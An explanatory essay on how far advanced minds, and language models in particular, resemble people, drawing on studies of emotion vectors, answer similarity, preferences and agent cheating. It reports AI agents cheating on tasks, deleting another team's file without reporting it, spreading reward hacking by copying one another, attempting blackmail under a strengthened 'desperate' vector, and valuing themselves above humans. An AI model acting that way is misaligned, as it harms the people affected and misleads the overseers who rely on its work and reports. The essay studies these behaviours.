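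Christiano is right that the human case is some evidence about whether advanced minds would be kind. People rescue stranded whales, which can't help them in return, so evolution can produce sympathy that extends well beyond an animal's own group. But human sympathy evolved in ancestors who raised helpless young and depended on one another, so it is better evidence about other social animals than about a mind with a different history. People also kill tens of billions of chickens a year for food, many of them after a life in cages, and many of the people who eat them would say they care about animals.

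The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different doubt in Nautilus, suggesting that the most advanced minds may not be conscious. In people, consciousness is associated with new tasks that need slow, careful attention, while an experienced driver can follow a familiar road without much thought. A superintelligence that had mastered everything might always work that way. Schneider thinks people value other species partly because they recognise a conscious life like their own, which is why most would recoil from killing a chimpanzee but not from eating an apple. A machine with no experiences of its own couldn't use them as a guide, so she asks why it would value living minds as people do.

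If Schneider is right, advanced minds may lack one important source of kindness, but they could have others. For example, a machine with no feelings could still have protecting living things as a final goal.

### Dangerous because they are like us

Soares and Schneider worry that other minds will be too different from people to care about them, but Conway Morris worries that aliens will be too similar. In *Predicting extraterrestrials* (2011), the abstract of a talk, he says that science fiction is almost certainly wrong to portray aliens as repulsively unfamiliar but may well be right to portray them as dangerous. He expects evolution to repeat itself, so he thinks intelligent aliens would resemble humans, whose history he calls "far-from-glorious". In AFP's *Law of probabilities backs hopes for E.T* (2010), he says they "could be like the Aztecs" and advises people not to answer if aliens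 make contact.

Even if advanced minds converged on something like the human mind, they might not treat us well. People can be generous to strangers, but they have also conquered and enslaved them. Harrison is more hopeful, and tells Live Science that human societies seem to be moving towards peaceful coexistence. He also thinks an aggressive civilisation might collapse, or a coalition of others might hold it back. Such a coalition would protect humanity only if it were powerful enough to resist, formed in time, and included us or cared about us.

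Schneider expects most advanced civilisations to have no interest in people. She still opposes sending powerful signals into space, because one hostile civilisation among millions could be catastrophic. Relying on friendliness would be safe only if it were nearly universal or well enforced.

### Indifference and hostility

A mind that is indifferent to others, rather than hostile, may still harm them while pursuing something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of the many species that humans are driving to extinction without intending to. The Yangtze river dolphin probably died out because of fishing gear, ships and dams, though few of the people involved wished it harm.

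Whether a mind was hostile or indifferent would matter to its potential victims. A hostile mind would spend resources on finding people who hid, but an indifferent one might never look for them if they had nothing it wanted. It would also have no wish to make them suffer. However, a hostile mind may have a grievance that people can settle. An indifferent mind would have none, so people would have to stay out of its way, make themselves useful or give it some reason to care.

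Hostility can also come from fear. *Out There No One Has a Right to Die* describes the dark forest hypothesis, in which the universe is full of hostile civilisations that keep silent for fear of being destroyed. It also describes a "Hobbesian trap" that could follow first contact. If two civilisations can't communicate well enough to trust each other, each may consider striking first, even if both would prefer peace.

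In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation gives the players a reason to cooperate. A first strike that destroyed the other side would remove that threat, which makes attacking more tempting. It would also be risky, since the attacker might miss a distant colony or reveal itself to a third civilisation. Better communication could prevent a war between two civilisations that feared each other, but it would do less to stop a mind that already understood people well and wanted to use their planet for another purpose.

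### Gentleness without trust

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people should meet a new kind of mind with gentleness and respect, but shouldn't assume that it will be gentle in return. He compares two documentaries. In *My Octopus Teacher*, the filmmaker Craig Foster visits a wild octopus every day, and she eventually touches his hand and later rests on his chest. *Grizzly Man* is about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears and refused to use bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

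One of the men who cleaned up the site said Treadwell had acted as if the bears were "people wearing bear costumes". Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, and he feels some sympathy for any mind in the same universe. But he asks whether such minds would "bow back". Foster's patience with the octopus worked partly because it could do him little harm.

Carlsmith also warns against the opposite mistake, treating a dangerous AI as an empty machine. Werner Herzog, the director of *Grizzly Man*, saw the bears this way, finding only "the overwhelming indifference of nature" in their faces. A mind that kills people might still have experiences that matter, just as an enemy soldier does. People can defend themselves against such a mind and still take its interests seriously, in the same way that Treadwell could have cared about the bears just as much from behind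 an electric fence.

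## Minds trained on human writing

The argument against anthropomorphising is strongest for a mind that shares no history with people. Language models share some because they learned from human writing, and they could have acquired human traits from it without being descended from people.

Training on human writing answers only part of the argument against anthropomorphism. A model's intelligence is still no reason to think it gets bored or resents its work. But its training is a reason to look for such traits, and researchers can look inside the model to see whether anything there functions as boredom or resentment does in humans.

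### How predicting text could produce human traits

In the first stage of training, a model reads part of a document and learns to predict what comes next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) explain why this would require some knowledge of emotion. A frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that can recognize the emotion will predict the text better. At this stage the model has no single personality and can continue either a love letter or a ransom note.

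Developers then train the model to write as one character, usually a helpful AI assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. The assistant may therefore show enthusiasm or frustration even if nobody intended it to.

Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in a novel. A gentle novelist can write a convincing murderer and work out how he would react to an insult without feeling insulted herself. Likewise, what the assistant says about its feelings is first evidence about the character, and is evidence about the model only if something inside the model works as the character describes.

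The difference matters less for predicting what the system will do. If a company lets an assistant control its email, and the character it plays would take revenge, real people will receive any vengeful messages it sends, whether or not anything inside the model feels vengeful.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

To find out what produced such behavior, Sofroniew and colleagues examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged these lists and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", the pattern of activity specific to that emotion. They also filtered out patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

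The vectors responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. The vectors' activity shifted as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

The vectors also affected the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues offered it 64 activities, two at a time, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The researchers then artificially strengthened one vector while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, an option rated d points above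 its rival wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a gain of 212 points turns an even choice into one that the option wins 77 per cent of the time. A loss of 303 points cuts its chance to 15 per cent.

Changing the vectors changed the model's choices, which is good evidence that its emotion concepts influence its behavior in some of the ways that emotions influence people's. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of feeling. A person who hears bad news usually stays upset for a while, but the researchers found no lasting activity in the model that corresponded to the assistant's mood. The vectors followed whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, including the emotions of other people in it. The model could keep track of the assistant's emotions only by referring back to earlier parts of the conversation.

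### Similar answers from different models

Models trained on much the same writing might also resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored the similarity of two answers by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with 1 as a perfect match. Answers from two different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, depending on the pair. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the model Qwen produced the same one word for word.

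These scores look less striking against a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even pairs with quite different ideas, such as one answer that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Some similarity remained against this baseline, since the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

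Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and a river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may have learned a human habit. To check, the researchers would have needed to know how often people choose a river. They ran a small online pilot but set aside the results because they suspected AI had written most of the replies.

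Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did collect human answers. They compared 102 people with seven models, each from a different developer, on three standard tests of creativity. In the table, 0 would mean that everyone's answers had the same meaning, and higher numbers mean more variety.

| Test | Variety among models | Variety among people |
|---|---|---|
| Think of unusual uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
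| Write a chain of associations from a starting word | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but the models' answers tended to be more alike. Instructions to be more creative reduced this difference without eliminating it. A single answer from a model can therefore look perfectly human even when the answers from several models, taken together, don't resemble those of any group of people.

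Having the same developer made little difference. On a larger set of objects, five models from Meta's Llama family scored 0.441 for variety, against 0.445 for models from separate companies. This points to causes common to the whole industry, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests similar designs, the task of predicting text, and overlapping methods in later training. If that is right, the seven models are closer to seven copies than to seven independent minds, and their agreement is weak evidence of what a mind with another origin would write.

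### Similar preferences

Models also resemble one another in what they say they want. In the study described by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, 23 language models chose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers put each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. They then gave every outcome x an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

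P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average score and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

If a mind prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot, no single set of scores can fit its preferences. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models did so in fewer than 1 per cent, and that models' preferences grew more alike as the models became more capable.

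This trend could arise because intelligence leads minds towards the same values, as some of the arguments about moral truth imply, or because more capable models learn the same human writing better. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need capable models trained on very different material, but nearly all current models learn from overlapping collections of human text.

The models' preferences also differ partly from those of the people who wrote the text. Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which models valued themselves above humans. Because picking "A" or "B" in reply to a question has no consequences for a model, the results are clearer evidence of what models say they prefer than of what they would do.

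### Ghosts and animals

In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that language models are a different kind of mind from any animal. He calls them ghosts, imperfect replicas distilled from human documents. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes because evolution has already set up most of its brain. Karpathy describes the first stage of a model's training as "our crappy evolution" because it also provides a starting point for later learning. But the model gets that starting point by imitating documents rather than through selection for survival.

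In his other essay, on the space of minds, Karpathy lists what these different pressures should produce. To survive, animals needed fear, anger and a good understanding of allies and rivals. Developers reward a model for completing tasks and pleasing users, so he expects it to guess which answers will score well on a test and to flatter people. He also expects its abilities to be more uneven than an animal's, because an animal that fails at one essential task may die, while a model that fails at one loses only a little reward.

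His example is that language models had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A person who could write a good essay about strawberries would not make that mistake. One reason is that models usually receive text in chunks of several letters rather than single letters. Karpathy found similar unevenness in programming. He said in October 2025, in comments quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that coding agents did well on code that often appears on the internet but were unhelpful on an unusual project of his own. Agents have become far better at programming since then, so particular gaps may not last, even if new ones appear elsewhere.

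Language models make some strange errors by imitating people too closely. Sofroniew and colleagues mention that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This would be an ordinary thing for a person to say, but the model has no body.

### How often models cheat

If training on human text fixed a model's character, models with similar training should behave similarly when they have a chance to cheat. The security startup Gray Swan tested this with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It gave 20 models ordinary tasks to carry out as agents and counted how often they took an illegitimate shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there were 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared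 file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

The table gives some of the results, including those from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
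| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. All of these systems learned from large amounts of human writing, so the writing alone can't explain how they behave. Similar training has evidently led models to choose similar metaphors, but they still differ in whether they follow the rules.

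The most likely cause is the later stages of training. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view after testing five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. It thought the rate of attempted cheating depended heavily on training techniques, not only on ability. The Chinese outlet Zhidongxi reported in July 2026 that the rate ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

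How often a model cheats can depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated if they had no teammates' work to look at, and 94 per cent cheated if they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Agents in the same group could therefore behave alike because they copy each other rather than because they converge independently.

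### Like people inside, or not

Predicting an AI with broadly human abilities poses problems whether it works internally much as people do or in some other way. Real systems may fall somewhere in between.

If an AI trained on human writing works as people do, we can predict it roughly as we predict each other, by imagining ourselves in its place. But because it would be software, its owners could run ten thousand copies, enlarge its memory and let each copy use what the others had learned. It might soon become far more capable than any person, and our experience of people would then be a poorer guide to its behavior.

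If it works in some other way, people can still learn its habits by watching it, but they won't know what produces them. Like the honest shopkeeper, an assistant that always reports its own errors may value honesty or may have worked out that someone is checking. We can reasonably guess a human colleague's motives from our own, but that guess might be worthless for an unfamiliar mind.

Researchers can ease the second problem by studying the mechanism directly, as Sofroniew and colleagues did. Some behavior may also be predictable whatever the mechanism, because there are few ways to do the task. For example, any mind that wants its proof to pass a proof checker has to supply a valid one.

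Language models resemble human minds in some ways but not others. Claude has concepts of emotion that affect its choices in recognisable ways, but it seems to keep track of them by rereading the conversation, which is not how human moods work. The resemblance may vary from trait to trait, so evidence that a model uses fear as humans do would not show that its loyalty is also human-like.

### What further training might change

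Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for results instead of for matching human text. In one common form, they also penalise it for moving too far from its starting behavior. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response y is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose human text has left a model with a 90 per cent chance of doing a task honestly and a 10 per cent chance of cheating, and cheating earns 1 more unit of reward. With β = 1, the chance of cheating rises to 23 per cent. With β = 0.25, it rises to 86 per cent.

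The formula also shows which human habits would last. If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was after training on human text, however long the reward training continues. A habit that lowers reward will fade, and will fade faster under a weak penalty. Real training is messier, and can change habits that nobody meant to reward or punish.

Research so far answers only part of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still used its emotion concepts after its later training, so at least one human-like feature survived that training. By contrast, InternetUA reports an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in worse ways.

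AlphaZero, which learned Go entirely by playing itself, is the nearest thing to a mind trained with no human examples. It beat AlphaGo, which had first trained on human games. For similar reasons, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, regards human text as a source of bias. Karpathy doubts that the example applies to the real world, because Go is small and closed by comparison. He thinks later training might make models more like animals, or might leave them as different from animals as planes are from birds.

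Predictions about models that redesign themselves are extrapolation. As with curiosity, a model might replace its emotion concepts with a more efficient method, or keep them because it valued them for their own sake. No experiment has shown which outcome current training would produce.

### Which comparisons with people have worked

Some researchers now think limited use of human comparisons is safer than banning them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Identifies ‘Emotional Vectors’ Inside Claude That Can Influence AI Behavior* describes the Anthropic study as a case for "calibrated" anthropomorphism. Under this approach, a human comparison is a hypothesis to test.

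One such hypothesis is that desperation makes a model behave badly, as it often does with people. Reitz (2026) recounts in *What Functional Emotion Actually Means* that the model became more likely to attempt blackmail when the Anthropic researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector. Someone who thought of the model as a calculator would have no reason to expect this. The comparison with people has another partial success in the spread of cheating among Vaid's agents, since people also cheat more readily when they see others get away with it.

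Comparing models to people has worked badly for matters that depend on having a body or a lasting mood, and for predicting which tasks are easy for a model. It has also led people to expect models to differ from one another more than they do. An employer who wants seven independent opinions can get them by asking seven people, but the answers from seven models might be close to a single opinion.

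In Vaid's experiments, 34 per cent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, most agents copied it even if the label said "rejected". A person who sees a colleague's cheat rejected would normally take it as a warning. The agents may have copied the cheat because a model trained to continue text treats it as an example of how to do the task, and the label does too little to counteract this.
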